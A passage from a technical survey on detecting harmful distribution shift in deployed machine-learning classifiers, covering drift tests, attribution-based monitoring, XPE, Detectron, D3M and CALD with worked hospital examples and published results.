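$T$ equals $1/12$ if the scores have the same distribution in both samples, and rises as high scores become more common in the target sample. One way to get a p-value is to shuffle the cases between the two samples many times and count how often $T$ is at least as large as the observed value.

Suppose the hospital uses the classifier's uncertainty as the score, and 2% of type A scans and 50% of type B scans are above some threshold. The contamination rate on the source is $0.9 \times 2\% + 0.1 \times 50\% = 6.8\%$. In case 2 the rate rises to 16.4%, which supports an alarm. In case 1 it stays at 6.8% if the classifier ignores brightness. If type B shrank to 5% of scans, the rate would fall to 4.4%, and the one-sided test would correctly raise no alarm.

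This improves on a test of equality, but it doesn't solve the problem of sample size. The chance variation in $T$ shrinks as the samples grow, so the test has no fixed margin. With a million cases on each side, a rise in contamination from 6.8% to 6.9% at one threshold would have a one-sided p-value of about 0.003. The word "non-negligible" describes which cases the test counts most, so a team with a large stream still needs to add a margin. The result also depends on the score. If the classifier is confidently wrong on a new kind of scan, its uncertainty will not rise, and a test based on uncertainty will miss the change.

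### Chest X-rays during Covid-19

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario. Covid-19 changed the images in early 2020, as an unusual pattern of lung damage became common and patients with other conditions stayed away. The measured performance of a classifier for 14 findings, such as pneumonia, nevertheless stayed stable.

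The drift test repeatedly compared 500 images from one period with 500 from an earlier one, using a compressed version of each image together with the classifier's outputs. It measured the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between the average features of two samples that can reflect differences in the whole distribution. With some delay, the test detected both the arrival of Covid-19 and the end of the first wave. The classifier's AUROC, averaged over the 14 findings, did not change meaningfully.

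A steady average AUROC is weaker evidence of a harmless shift than it seems, because it can hide a change in one finding. In simulated shifts between the system's hospitals, the average scores changed by less than 3%, while the scores for single findings changed more. The labels came from software that reads radiologists' reports, and the pandemic may have affected those reports too. AUROC also doesn't measure calibration.

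The same study shows that the sensitivity of an input test has little to do with harm. The test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected an increase in patients aged 65 and over only at 30%. The AUROC was stable for most of these simulated shifts. When the study simulated a rise in male patients, the p-value never fell below 0.1 with 500 images in each sample, but with 4,000 it fell below 0.05 at an increase of 40%.

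Kore and colleagues conclude instead from the stable AUROC that hospitals should monitor inputs, because performance measures miss drift, and that an input alarm should prompt a new evaluation of the model. One of their reasons, that an audit can go out of date, is convincing even for an operator who cares only about harm. If the hospital's auditors always label 90 type A scans and 10 type B scans, they will still find an error rate of about 6% in case 2, when the true rate is 10%. From an alarm about the mix of scans, they would learn that they need to change the sample.

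In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) report a more controlled experiment that separates changes in the inputs from their effect on the model. They applied 30 alterations, such as blur, noise and changes of contrast, to chest X-rays and tested two public classifiers. A monitor of the classifiers' internal features raised an alarm in 97% of cases, even though each test compared only 200 images with 200 others. They also altered the internal features in six ways that have no effect on the final layer's output, which stayed the same to 13 decimal places. The feature monitor raised an alarm for all six changes, and a monitor of the outputs raised none.

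They then tried to predict the rise in the Brier score from the size of the drift. Distances between internal features did no better than always guessing the average rise. For losses in AUROC and in F1, a score that combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of cases found, one of the feature distances was the best predictor. The size of a shift can therefore give some indication of harm. Neither classifier reached the study's minimum AUROC of 0.75 on these images, so the experiment is better evidence of what monitors respond to than of how often such alterations would harm patients.

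### What a quiet monitor can miss

If the error at each input stays the same, there is a simple limit on how much harm an input change can do. Losses between 0 and 1 give

$$R_T - R_S = \sum_x \left[p_T(x) - p_S(x)\right] r_S(x) \;\le\; \sum_x \max\left(p_T(x) - p_S(x),\, 0\right).$$

The right-hand side is the total variation distance, the share of probability that has moved from some inputs to others. To be sure of catching every input change that raises the error rate by more than 2 points, the hospital would have to raise an alarm whenever this distance exceeds 0.02. In case 1, the difference in brightness alone puts the distance at 0.19 or more, so the scanner would set off the alarm. A threshold of 0.2 might prevent this alarm, but it could also miss an input change that raises the error rate by as much as 20 points.

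Few input changes come close to this worst case, so a team can reasonably choose a threshold well above 0.02, but a higher threshold can miss a small, harmful change. Suppose a clinic starts sending the hospital a new kind of scan, which makes up 3% of the total, and the classifier gets every one wrong. The error rate rises from 6% to 8.8%, which is more than the tolerance. The KS gap of any single feature can rise by at most 0.03, about as much as a minor seasonal change in brightness might cause, so a threshold of 0.05 would raise no alarm for either change.

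## Weighting input drift by what the model relies on

The distances in the last section treat all features alike, so a large change in a feature that the model barely uses outranks a small change in one that decides most of its predictions. An engineer can correct for this by weighting each feature's drift by the feature's effect on the model.

### Drift multiplied by importance

Suppose a hospital predicts how many days a patient will stay with the linear model

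$$f(x) = 5 + 0.1\,x_1 + 0.9\,x_2,$$

where $x_1$ is the distance to the patient's home and $x_2$ is a severity score taken on admission. On the source, the two features are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, so a value of 1 means one standard deviation above average. The hospital then takes over a rural clinic. The average distance rises by 1 and the average severity by 0.3.

A feature's importance is how far it typically moves the prediction away from its average. In this model it is proportional to the coefficient. If $s_i$ is the drift of feature $i$ and $w_i$ its share of the total importance, the weighted drift is

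$$S = \sum_i w_i s_i, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

| | Distance | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Drift (Wasserstein distance) | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Importance weight | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Weighted drift | 0.10 | 0.27 |

Severity is the better place to start, as the weighted figures indicate, because its drift adds 0.27 days to the average prediction, while the drift in distance adds 0.10. An engineer using the raw figures would start with distance.

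*Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark* (Soukup, Plny and colleagues, 2025) applied this formula to a year of encrypted internet traffic, which a classifier sorted by service. The weights were the classifier's feature importances. With the classifier unchanged, weighting cut the number of alarms from 335 to 191 and the average drift from 0.086 to 0.053. The lower average suggests that the features the classifier relied on had drifted less than the rest.

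But fewer alarms were not an improvement here. The classifier's F1 score dropped sharply in March, after a change in the equipment that records the traffic, and did not recover. With one check a day, 191 alarms cannot cover every day from April to December, so the weighted monitor must have raised no alarm on dozens of days when the classifier was doing badly. When each alarm led to retraining, the weighted monitor raised 33 alarms and the unweighted one 28, and the mean F1 score was about 0.86 with both.

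### Drift in the model's attributions

An importance weight is an average over the source, so it cannot reflect a change in how the model uses a feature. The alternative is to compute how much each feature contributed to each prediction, and to test whether these contributions, called attributions, have shifted. Attributions are usually Shapley values, which the causal method above used to divide a rise in error among mechanisms. Here they divide one prediction among the features. The calculation replaces the risk $R(A)$ with $v_x(T)$, the expected prediction for a case when only its features in the set $T$ are known. The attributions of a case add up to the difference between its prediction and the average prediction. In the hospital's linear model they are $0.1x_1$ and $0.9x_2$. The takeover moves their averages by 0.10 and 0.27 days, which equal the weighted drifts in the table. For nonlinear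 models, the shift in average attribution can differ from the weighted drift.

Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, detect changes in how a model uses its features. They compute feature attributions for held-out source cases and for new cases, then train a second classifier to distinguish the two groups using only the attributions. If its AUROC is about 0.5, the model uses its features as before. If it is higher, the second classifier's coefficients indicate which features' contributions have changed.

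In one simulation, the outcome was the product of two features plus noise, and only the correlation between the features changed, from 0 to 0.2. With 50,000 cases in each sample, KS tests on the features gave p-values of 0.33 and 0.60, while tests on their attributions gave p-values below $10^{-147}$. When Mougan and colleagues instead shifted a feature that had no bearing on the outcome by one standard deviation, the inputs differed significantly but the attributions and predictions did not. Testing attributions therefore avoided a false alarm, because the changed feature didn't affect the model's output.

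In another simulation, a monitor of attributions would raise a false alarm for an operator who cares about harm, although Mougan and colleagues present the result as an advantage of attributions. On the source, one feature ranges from 0 to 1, the other ranges from 1 to 2, and the outcome is their sum. On the target, the two ranges are swapped. The predictions keep the same distribution, so a monitor of outputs raises no alarm, but the attributions of both features change. The outcome is still the sum of the features, so a linear model that has learned this rule makes no more errors than before.

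They also trained a model on Californian data from 2014 to predict who commutes for more than 20 minutes, and applied it across the United States in 2018. The detector's AUROC was closest to its baseline for California and highest for Puerto Rico, where citizenship status contributed most to the difference. The AUROC ranks places by how differently the model behaves there, which need not match the increase in its errors. Mougan and colleagues say the method cannot predict a loss of performance.

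### Where drift and harm come apart

Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024) write in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* that monitoring services from Amazon and Google track attributions and treat changes in them as a sign of possible degradation. They warn that a shift in an important feature can be misleading if the model is robust to it.

The values of an important feature can also shift toward easier cases. Suppose the hospital's model is wrong by 2 days on average for patients of above-average severity and by 1 day for the others, or 1.5 days overall. If severity rises by 0.3, about 62% of patients are above the old average and the error grows to 1.62 days. If severity falls by 0.3, the error shrinks to 1.38 days. The weighted drift is 0.27 in both cases because it measures the size of the shift, not its direction.

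Weighting by importance can also understate a harmful shift when a feature leaves its old range. Suppose the model also adds 4 days for patients whose blood glucose is above 20 mmol/L, which applies to 0.5% of source patients, so glucose has less than 5% of the total importance. The laboratory then starts to report in mg/dL, which makes every number 18 times larger. Almost every patient is now above 20, and almost every prediction is about 4 days too long. The KS gap for glucose is nearly 1, but multiplied by its weight it is about 0.05, half the weighted gap for the small rise in severity. A distance without an upper limit, such as the Wasserstein distance, would catch this change because the values move so far. Attribution drift would catch it with any distance, since it recomputes each feature's contribution on the new data.

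Correlated features cause another problem. Suppose nurses record a second severity score $x_3$, which has a correlation of $\rho$ with $x_2$ and which the model ignores. Knowing $x_3$ helps to predict $x_2$, so it changes the expected prediction, and $x_3$ earns a share of the credit:

$$\phi_3 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho \cdot 0.9\, x_3.$$

With $\rho = 0.8$, the unused score gets about a third of the total importance. If the nurses change how they score, the weighted drift jumps although no prediction changes. Another version of the Shapley value draws unknown features independently of the known ones and gives $x_3$ a value of zero, but it evaluates the model on combinations of values that may never occur. If two features are near copies, even this version gives importances that depend on chance in training. A model that uses only one copy and a model that uses half of each make almost the same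 predictions on the source, but their importances differ.

Watching only the list of most important features is an even weaker check. In *FMMO*, Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026) added noise to the inputs of tree-based models while keeping the labels. On a survey of household spending, strong noise lowered the AUROC of gradient-boosted trees from 85.4% to 79.5%, but the five most important features and their order did not change. On the same data, the AUROC of a random forest fell only from 87.0% to 86.6%, but just one of its top three features kept its place.

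In an experiment on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, strong artificial drift in age and race raised the false positive rate from 38% to 70% for the protected group and from 10% to 36% for the privileged group. Age was not among the top five features before or after the drift. This is good evidence against monitoring the feature ranking, but Mougan and colleagues' detector compares whole distributions of attributions and might have caught some of these changes.

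### Attribution drift as an early warning

Attributions can be useful because they sometimes change before the error rate does. Szandala and Raczkowski (2026), in *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*, simulated drift for a classifier of graphs, which are networks of nodes joined by edges. Most positive cases in the simulations contain two patterns, and either is enough to recognize them. If the drift erodes one pattern first, the classifier relies on the other, so its attributions change while its predictions stay correct.

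They group edges by the number of connections at each end, and measure how much attribution the important groups have lost:

$$D(t) = \frac{\sum_{i \in K} v_{\text{ref},i} - \sum_{i \in K} v_{t,i}}{\sum_{i \in K} v_{\text{ref},i}}.$$

$K$ is the set of groups that mattered most on the reference data, and $v_{\text{ref},i}$ and $v_{t,i}$ are the attributions of group $i$ on that data and at time $t$. Drift counted as harmful when conformal prediction failed. This method outputs a set of possible answers meant to contain the right one at a chosen rate, here 90%. There were 30 runs for each kind of drift.

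| Drift | Median warning before harm, in batches |
|---|---|
| Nodes of one pattern disappear | 13 |
| Edges of one pattern thin out | 9 |
| Nodes disappear while irrelevant ones arrive | 8 |
| Both patterns collapse at once | −1 |
| Edges move to new nodes | −14 |
| Harmless extra edges | no alarm in 30 runs |
| More background edges, which does harm | no alarm in 30 runs |

Early warning depended on the classifier having another pattern to fall back on. Of 30 classifiers trained in the same way, 18 stayed at least 96% accurate with one pattern deleted. When nodes disappeared, the alarm for these 18 came a median of 29 batches before the harm. For the other 12, it usually came after the harm.

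Extra background edges broke the 90% guarantee in every run, but $D(t)$ raised no alarm because the classifier still relied on the same patterns. $D(t)$ also measures only loss of reliance, so it could miss the glucose error, in which the model starts relying on a feature that used to be unimportant. A second measure, which compares the distribution of attribution over the groups, detected the extra background edges and gave early warning when edges moved, but Szandala and Raczkowski added it after seeing the first results. A simple measure of the graph's structure also detected the extra background edges in every run, but at the default threshold it raised false alarms in 87% of the harmless runs.

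### Estimating the change in error feature by feature

None of these measures has a sign, so none can tell a shift toward hard cases from a shift toward easy ones. Decker and colleagues try to supply the sign without labels from the target. Their method, Explanatory Performance Estimation (XPE), pairs new cases with labeled source cases by optimal transport, which finds the matching with the smallest total squared distance. Each new case $x$ borrows the label $y'$ of its source partner $x'$. For any set $A$ of features, the method then builds a hybrid case that has the new values for the features in $A$ and the partner's values for the rest, and computes the loss

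$$v(A) = L\big(f(x_A, x'_{A^c}),\, y'\big).$$

The Shapley values of $v$ divide the estimated change in loss among the features.

Suppose a new patient at the hospital has distance 1.5 and severity 0.5, and the patient's source partner has 0.5 and 0.2. The model predicts 5.60 days for the new patient and 5.23 for the partner. If the partner stayed 5 days, the estimated absolute error rises by 0.37 days, 0.10 from distance and 0.27 from severity. If the partner stayed 6 days, it falls by the same amounts. The features have drifted equally far in both cases, but the estimate shows harm in the first and improvement in the second.

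The estimate depends on the borrowed label being right for the shifted case. If severity scores rose because staff now fill in a new form, the patients are no sicker and the partner's stay is a reasonable guess. If the patients are sicker, they will stay longer, as the model predicts, and the method counts a correct adjustment as an error. Decker and colleagues prove that if the outcome probabilities of each source case and its shifted version differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in total variation distance, and the loss never exceeds 1, the estimated loss is within $2\varepsilon$ of the true one. The assumption of similar outcome probabilities is more plausible for a dirty camera lens than for a changing population. For the bound to guarantee accuracy within the 2 points that the hospital tolerates in its scan classifier, $\varepsilon$ must be at most 0.01, which nobody can check without labels.

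They tested XPE on four sets of images, including chest X-rays, with eight kinds of corruption such as fog and specks. The score was the correlation between the loss attributed to a group of pixels and the actual change in loss when those pixels were restored. On the X-rays, XPE scored between 0.25 and 0.79. Versions of the two simpler approaches, which multiplied attributions by the KS test result for each pixel or compared attributions before and after the shift, scored between −0.01 and 0.10, so they were nearly useless for locating the harm. This experiment favors XPE, though, because the corruptions don't change the images' labels.

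XPE did much worse on tabular data. Decker and colleagues deleted a quarter of the values in one column, filled the gaps with the column's average, and compared the loss attributed to that column with the true effect. Across four datasets and two models, XPE's correlation was 0.43 in one case and at most 0.12 in the other seven. The simpler measures never exceeded 0.10, but a correlation of 0.05 is too weak to use for deciding which column to repair.

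### When only the outcomes change

Attributions depend only on the model and its inputs, so they miss case 3 of the first hospital example, as every label-free monitor does. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), which extends Mougan and colleagues' method, states this as a negative result. Suppose a new discharge policy makes distance add 0.9 days per standard deviation and severity only 0.1, the reverse of what the model learned. The model's predictions gain an additional error with a standard deviation of about 1.1 days, but neither the weighted drift nor the attributions change.

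Attribution drift and weighted drift show whether the model's behavior has changed, and through which features, but not whether the model is now wrong. XPE estimates the error, but it assumes that the outcomes have stayed the same. Once the hospital has new labels, it can train a second model on the recent patients and compare the two models' attributions on the same cases. Most of the attribution in the second model would go to distance, which would show that the relation between distance and length of stay has changed.

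## Testing for harmful shift with models trained to disagree

Drift in the inputs or the attributions shows that something has changed, but not whether the classifier is still reliable on the new inputs. One way to investigate this without labels is to train a second classifier to match the deployed one on source data and disagree with it on the new data. If this works, the two classifiers fit the source data equally well but contradict each other on the new data, and the source data do not show which is right.

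The earlier simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas is an example. On the source, the deployed classifier separates a central cluster from an arc of outer points with a straight line, but a second classifier with a closed curve around the cluster fits just as well. On the target, the outer points form a full circle. If the line lies halfway between the centre and the circle, the two classifiers disagree on two-thirds of the outer points, or a third of all points.

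In the simulation the curve is right and the line is wrong, but the source data would look the same if the line were the true rule. The deployed classifier would then make no errors on the target, and the curve would still disagree with it on a third of the points there. So disagreement measures how much the source data leave the target labels undetermined, which is not the same as the classifier's error.

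### PQ learning

The idea comes from PQ learning, a framework that Goldwasser and colleagues proposed in 2020 and named after the source distribution $P$ and the target distribution $Q$. Standard learning theory bounds a classifier's error only on the distribution that supplied its training data. PQ learning allows any target distribution, but lets the classifier decline to answer, or "reject", some inputs. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2023), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, summarize its guarantee. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

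$$\text{rej}_P + \text{err}_Q \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\text{rej}_P$ is the share of source inputs that the classifier rejects and $\text{err}_Q$ is the share of target inputs that it accepts and gets wrong. The guarantee has to cover both, since a classifier that rejected everything would never make an error.

The algorithm, Rejectron, starts with a classifier $h$ that makes no errors on $n$ labeled source cases. It then searches the same model class for a classifier $c$ that differs from $h$ on as many accepted target inputs as possible. The score of $c$ is the share of target inputs on which the two differ, minus $n+1$ times the share of source inputs on which they differ. A single difference on the source lowers the score by $(n+1)/n$, which is more than $c$ could gain by differing on every target input. Rejectron rejects every input on which $c$ and $h$ differ, and repeats the search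 until no candidate scores above $\varepsilon$.

This works if the model class contains the true rule. The true rule makes no errors on the source, so it agrees with $h$ there and is one of the candidates. If $h$ accepted and misclassified more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the target inputs, the true rule would disagree with $h$ on all of those inputs and score above $\varepsilon$, so the search would not have stopped.

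If no candidate can disagree with $h$, then $h$ makes few errors, but if some candidate can, $h$ may be right or wrong. Rosenfeld and Garg's error bound relies on the first inference. The argument assumes noiseless labels and a true rule that is the same on source and target, so it does not cover concept shift.

Ginsberg and colleagues list three obstacles to using Rejectron in practice. It handles only two classes, it has no protection against overfitting, and each search needs a dataset of $n^2+n$ cases for a source sample of size $n$, or about 100 million cases when $n$ is 10,000.

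### How Detectron works

Ginsberg and colleagues removed these obstacles and turned the idea into a hypothesis test called Detectron. It checks whether a batch of unlabeled target inputs is easier to disagree on than a source batch of the same size.

With two classes, one can train a classifier to disagree by flipping the labels. With $N$ classes there are several ways to disagree, so Detectron uses a special loss. If $f(x)$ is the deployed classifier's answer and $g_c(x)$ is the probability that the disagreeing classifier $g$ gives to class $c$, the disagreement loss is

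$$\tilde\ell(x) = -\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{c \neq f(x)} \ln g_c(x).$$

The loss is lowest when $g$ gives no probability to $f(x)$ and divides the probability equally among the other classes. With three classes and $f(x)=3$, the minimum is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, at probabilities of ½, ½ and 0. Maximizing the ordinary loss for class 3 instead makes training unstable, because that loss grows without limit as the probability of class 3 approaches zero.

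Up to a constant factor, the disagreeing classifier minimizes

$$\sum_{\text{source}} \ell\big(g(x_i), y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_{\text{target}} \tilde\ell(\tilde x_i), \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{|Q|+1},$$

where $\ell$ is the ordinary cross-entropy loss and $|Q|$ is the number of target inputs in the batch. The weight $\lambda$ comes from a counting argument. Suppose each correct answer on the source earns 1 point and each disagreement on the target earns $\lambda$. For a batch of 10 inputs, $\lambda$ is 1/11, so disagreeing on all ten earns 10/11, which is less than one correct answer on the source. Fitting the source therefore takes priority. This is exact for counts of correct answers but only approximate for the smooth loss that training minimizes. As a further safeguard, Detectron stops training if accuracy on held-out source cases falls by more than 5 points.

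The whole test has four steps:

1. Train up to five disagreeing classifiers in sequence. Each starts from the deployed classifier and tries to disagree only on the target inputs where all the earlier ones still agree with it.
2. Compute the disagreement rate $\phi_Q$, which for Detectron is the share of target inputs on which at least one of the five gives a different answer from the deployed classifier.
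3. Draw a random batch of the same size from source cases that played no part in training, repeat steps 1 and 2 on it, and record the rate $\phi_P$. Do this 100 times.
4. Raise an alarm if $\phi_Q$ is above the 95th percentile of the 100 values of $\phi_P$.

Step 3 is necessary because Detectron measures disagreement on the same inputs it used to train the disagreeing classifiers, which inflates the rate. In a test with batches of 50 photographs, these classifiers disagreed with the deployed one on roughly a quarter to a half of the images even without a shift. An alternative is to train on half of the batch and measure on the other half. Ginsberg and colleagues prove that such a test can detect covariate shift correctly, but a batch of ten inputs would leave only five for measurement.

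They also tested a variant that averages the class probabilities from the deployed classifier and the disagreeing ones, then computes the entropy of the average, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, calibrated in the same way, compares the entropies of target and source inputs.

### Detection from small batches

Ginsberg and colleagues used three natural shifts. CIFAR-10.1 is a newer test set for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Camelyon17 contains images of lymph-node tissue, and the target comes from a hospital that supplied no training data. In the heart disease data, the source records come from Cleveland and Hungary, and the target records come from Switzerland and Long Beach. The table gives the share of 100 random target batches on which each test raised an alarm at the 5% level.

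| Shift | Inputs in batch | Detectron, disagreement | Detectron, entropy | Best existing test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 10 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| | 20 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| | 50 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Camelyon17 | 10 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.42 |
| | 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| | 50 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Heart disease | 10 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| | 20 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| | 50 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

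Detectron's advantage was largest on Camelyon17 with batches of ten images, where it raised an alarm 97% of the time, compared with 42% for the best of seven existing tests. The last column favors the existing tests, because the best one differs from row to row and nobody could have picked it in advance. But earlier researchers had validated two of the strongest existing tests only on samples of 200 or more, and on the heart disease records a classifier trained to tell source data from target data matched Detectron at about 40 patients.

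All three shifts were harmful. The deployed model's accuracy fell from 87% to 77% on CIFAR-10.1 and from 93% to 81% on Camelyon17, and the AUROC of the boosted trees fell from 0.88 to 0.70 on the heart disease records. The table therefore shows Detectron's power, but not how often it raises an alarm for a benign shift. On the CIFAR images, as more disagreeing classifiers were added, the deployed classifier became more accurate on the inputs that none of them had contradicted, so they tended to contradict it first where it was wrong.

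### Overfitting, model class and cost

A large neural network can memorize a small batch, so with enough training the disagreeing classifiers contradict the deployed one on every input, with or without a shift. Both disagreement rates are then 1, $\phi_Q$ cannot exceed the threshold, and Detectron never raises an alarm. Overfitting therefore removes the test's power but adds no false alarms, as long as the calibration rounds use exactly the same training procedure. In a test with 100 CIFAR images, the gap between the two rates was widest after about 50 training steps, and ten steps were enough to separate shifted from unshifted batches almost perfectly. Ginsberg and colleagues suggest choosing the amount of training so that the rate on source batches is about 0.5.

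Detectron can also miss harmful shift when the deployed model's class is too simple, because the disagreeing classifiers belong to the same class. In the example with the circle, suppose the cluster has a radius of 0.25 and Detectron can only draw straight lines. A second line that still separates the source points can contradict the deployed one on at most about 4% of the target points, and any number of such lines together can contradict it on at most about 9%. The deployed line gets a third of the target points wrong, but the other lines make nearly the same mistakes. Ginsberg and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and argue that a model class this simple will often do badly on the source too, so few teams would deploy it. In this example, though, the line separates the source points very well.

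A very flexible model class has the opposite problem. In a toy example where the true boundary is a quadratic curve, quadratic classifiers could disagree only on target points far from the source, while higher-degree polynomials could also disagree on points close to it. Ginsberg and colleagues accept that more shifts then count as harmful, because more rules fit the data. A team that replaces a small model with a large one should therefore expect more alarms on the same data stream, even if the larger model makes fewer errors.

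Training five disagreeing networks of moderate size (ResNet-18) took at most about two minutes on one graphics processor. At two minutes each, 100 calibration rounds take a little over three hours. The team can run them before deployment but has to repeat them for each batch size, because small batches are easier to memorize. Testing each new batch takes another two minutes, and the monitor needs access to the source data throughout.

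### D3M

Hospitals may not be allowed to store patient records everywhere they run a model. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* proposes D3M, a three-stage test that needs neither the source data nor any training once the model is in use. It draws classifiers at random from a distribution of plausible ones instead of training them to disagree.

In the training stage, the team gives the classifier a Bayesian last layer. For each input, this layer outputs a normal distribution over each class's score instead of a single score. The classifier's answer $\bar y_i$ for input $i$ is the class with the highest average probability.

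In the calibration stage, D3M repeatedly draws a batch of $m$ inputs from held-out source data. For every input it draws a random set of scores, converts them into probabilities, and draws a class from those probabilities. It does this $K$ times and keeps the highest disagreement rate:

$$\phi = \max_{k \le K} \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\{\hat y_i^{(k)} \neq \bar y_i\},$$

where $\hat y_i^{(k)}$ is the class from draw $k$. The values of $\phi$ from all the source batches form the reference distribution.

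During deployment, D3M computes $\phi$ the same way for a batch of new inputs and raises an alarm if $\phi$ reaches the $1-\alpha$ quantile of the reference values. This takes only an ordinary prediction for each input and some random draws, so D3M can run on a small device.

Suppose, at the hospital with two types of scan, a random draw differs from the classifier's answer on 5% of type A scans and 30% of type B scans. The average disagreement rate on the source is 7.5%, and the highest of 100 draws on a batch of 1,000 scans is typically about 9.5%. In case 2, where type B rises from 10% to 30% of scans, the average rate is 12.5% and the highest is about 15%, so D3M raises an alarm. In case 1, D3M raises no alarm if the classifier is unaffected by the changes that the new scanner makes. If type B became rarer, the rate would fall and D3M would correctly raise no alarm.

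The example also shows that $\phi$ would not rise for a new kind of scan that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence. D3M draws the scores for each input separately, so $\phi$ is in effect the classifier's average uncertainty on the batch plus an allowance for chance. Randomness in the last layer alone also gives too little variety, because most of the sampled scores lead to the same answer. D3M therefore draws a class at random instead of taking the most probable one, and adjusts how spread out the probabilities are with a temperature that the team has to choose.

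If there is no shift, D3M raises an alarm with probability about $\alpha$. The paper also proves, under assumptions about the shift and the true labels, that D3M detects harmful shifts with high probability given enough inputs, and that it seldom raises an alarm for a shift that leaves performance intact. Of the seven methods the paper compares, only D3M has both guarantees, and Detectron has only the detection guarantee. No label-free monitor can detect case 3, so any detection guarantee for such a monitor must exclude that case by assumption.

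The paper tested D3M on the same three datasets as Detectron and on records from general internal medicine, where the model predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days. It reports that D3M detected harmful shifts at rates competitive with those of existing tests and raised few false alarms on harmless ones. D3M requires training the model's feature extractor by gradient descent, so unlike Detectron, it cannot monitor boosted trees.

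### CALD for pretrained tabular models

Some recent models for tabular data, called prior-fitted networks, need no training on the task. Researchers train them on millions of synthetic datasets. The user then gives the network a labeled table and some new rows, and it predicts the outcomes for the new rows in a single pass. Detectron therefore has no training run to repeat. Nguyen and colleagues designed CALD (Calibrated Anchor-Loss Disagreement) for two such networks, TabPFN and TabICL.

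CALD needs an anchor set, which is a fixed set of labeled source cases that are not in the table given to the network. It adjusts the last part of the network, the decoder, for 50 steps so as to minimize the ordinary loss on the anchor cases plus Detectron's disagreement loss on a batch of 128 new cases. The statistic $\lambda$ is the loss on the anchor cases afterwards. (It has nothing to do with the weight $\lambda$ in Detectron.)

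If the new cases resemble the source, changing the network's answers on them makes its answers on the anchor cases worse, so the anchor loss stays high. If they are very different, the network can change its answers on them and still improve on the anchor cases, so the anchor loss is lower. CALD therefore raises an alarm when $\lambda$ is below the 5% quantile of the values from 50 unshifted batches. Detectron holds performance on the source roughly fixed and measures how much disagreement is possible, whereas CALD encourages disagreement and measures how much performance on the source drops.

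For a small step of size $\eta$, the change in the anchor loss $L_a$ is approximately

$$\Delta L_a \approx -\eta \lVert g_a \rVert^2 - \eta \langle g_a, g_e \rangle,$$

where $g_a$ is the gradient of the anchor loss and $g_e$ is the gradient of the disagreement loss. When the two goals conflict, the inner product $\langle g_a, g_e \rangle$ is negative and the anchor loss falls more slowly or even rises.

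Nguyen and colleagues prove that the expected anchor loss is lower for shifted batches than for unshifted ones if $\varepsilon < \gamma / B$. Here $\gamma$ measures how strongly the two goals conflict on source data, $\varepsilon$ is an upper bound on how similar the network's internal features are for anchor cases and shifted cases, and $B$ is a constant that depends on the network and the data. They estimated these quantities on ten benchmarks and found that the condition held on none of them. The theorem applies only to shifts far more extreme than those in the benchmarks.

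They then measured gradient conflict directly and found less of it on shifted batches in nine of the ten datasets. On the two datasets where the difference was smallest or had the wrong sign, CALD's statistic also barely separated shifted from unshifted batches. This is good evidence that the proposed mechanism is real, but the evidence for CALD's power comes from experiments rather than from the theorem.

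The main experiment is the 14-dataset one from the first section, where a shift counts as harmful if accuracy falls by more than about 4.8 points. The table below averages the published rates over the seven harmful and the seven benign shifts.

| Detector | Alarm rate on harmful shifts | Silent on benign shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
| Test on the highest class probability | 95% | 45% |
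| GradOrth, a score based on gradients | 76% | 64% |
| Distance to the nearest training points | 86% | 14% |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that no existing detector matches CALD's balance between detecting harmful shifts and ignoring benign ones. These averages support that conclusion for TabICL. With TabPFN, GradOrth detects practically the same share of harmful shifts as CALD and raises fewer alarms on benign ones. On Camelyon17, CALD raised an alarm on only 19% of batches with TabPFN, compared with 100% with TabICL. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that TabPFN's decoder, which is about a tenth the size of TabICL's, is too small to pick up subtle changes in particular groups.

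The published rates are also somewhat optimistic. The experiment used data known to be shifted to help choose the step size for each dataset, and a team monitoring a new stream would not have such data. The bound of about 7% on false alarms without a shift doesn't apply when the step size is chosen this way. Nguyen and colleagues report that a fixed step size gives similar detection on average, with a false-alarm rate close to the bound, so a fixed one is the better choice for monitoring.

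### Whether disagreement indicates harm

Ginsberg and colleagues call a shift harmful if there are at least two classifiers with low loss on the source that disagree with each other more often on the target than on the source. This definition doesn't include the deployed model's error or a tolerance. So in the circle example, the shift would count as harmful even if the straight line were the true rule and the deployed classifier made no errors.

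Detectron's false-alarm rate has the same weakness. All 100 calibration rounds use source data, so the 5% applies only when there is no shift. Suppose the hospital's new scanner leaves a faint grain that no source image has, and the grain doesn't affect the deployed classifier's predictions. A flexible disagreeing classifier could learn to change its answer whenever the grain is present, without changing its answers on source images. Detectron would then raise an alarm even though the deployed classifier's error rate is still 6%.

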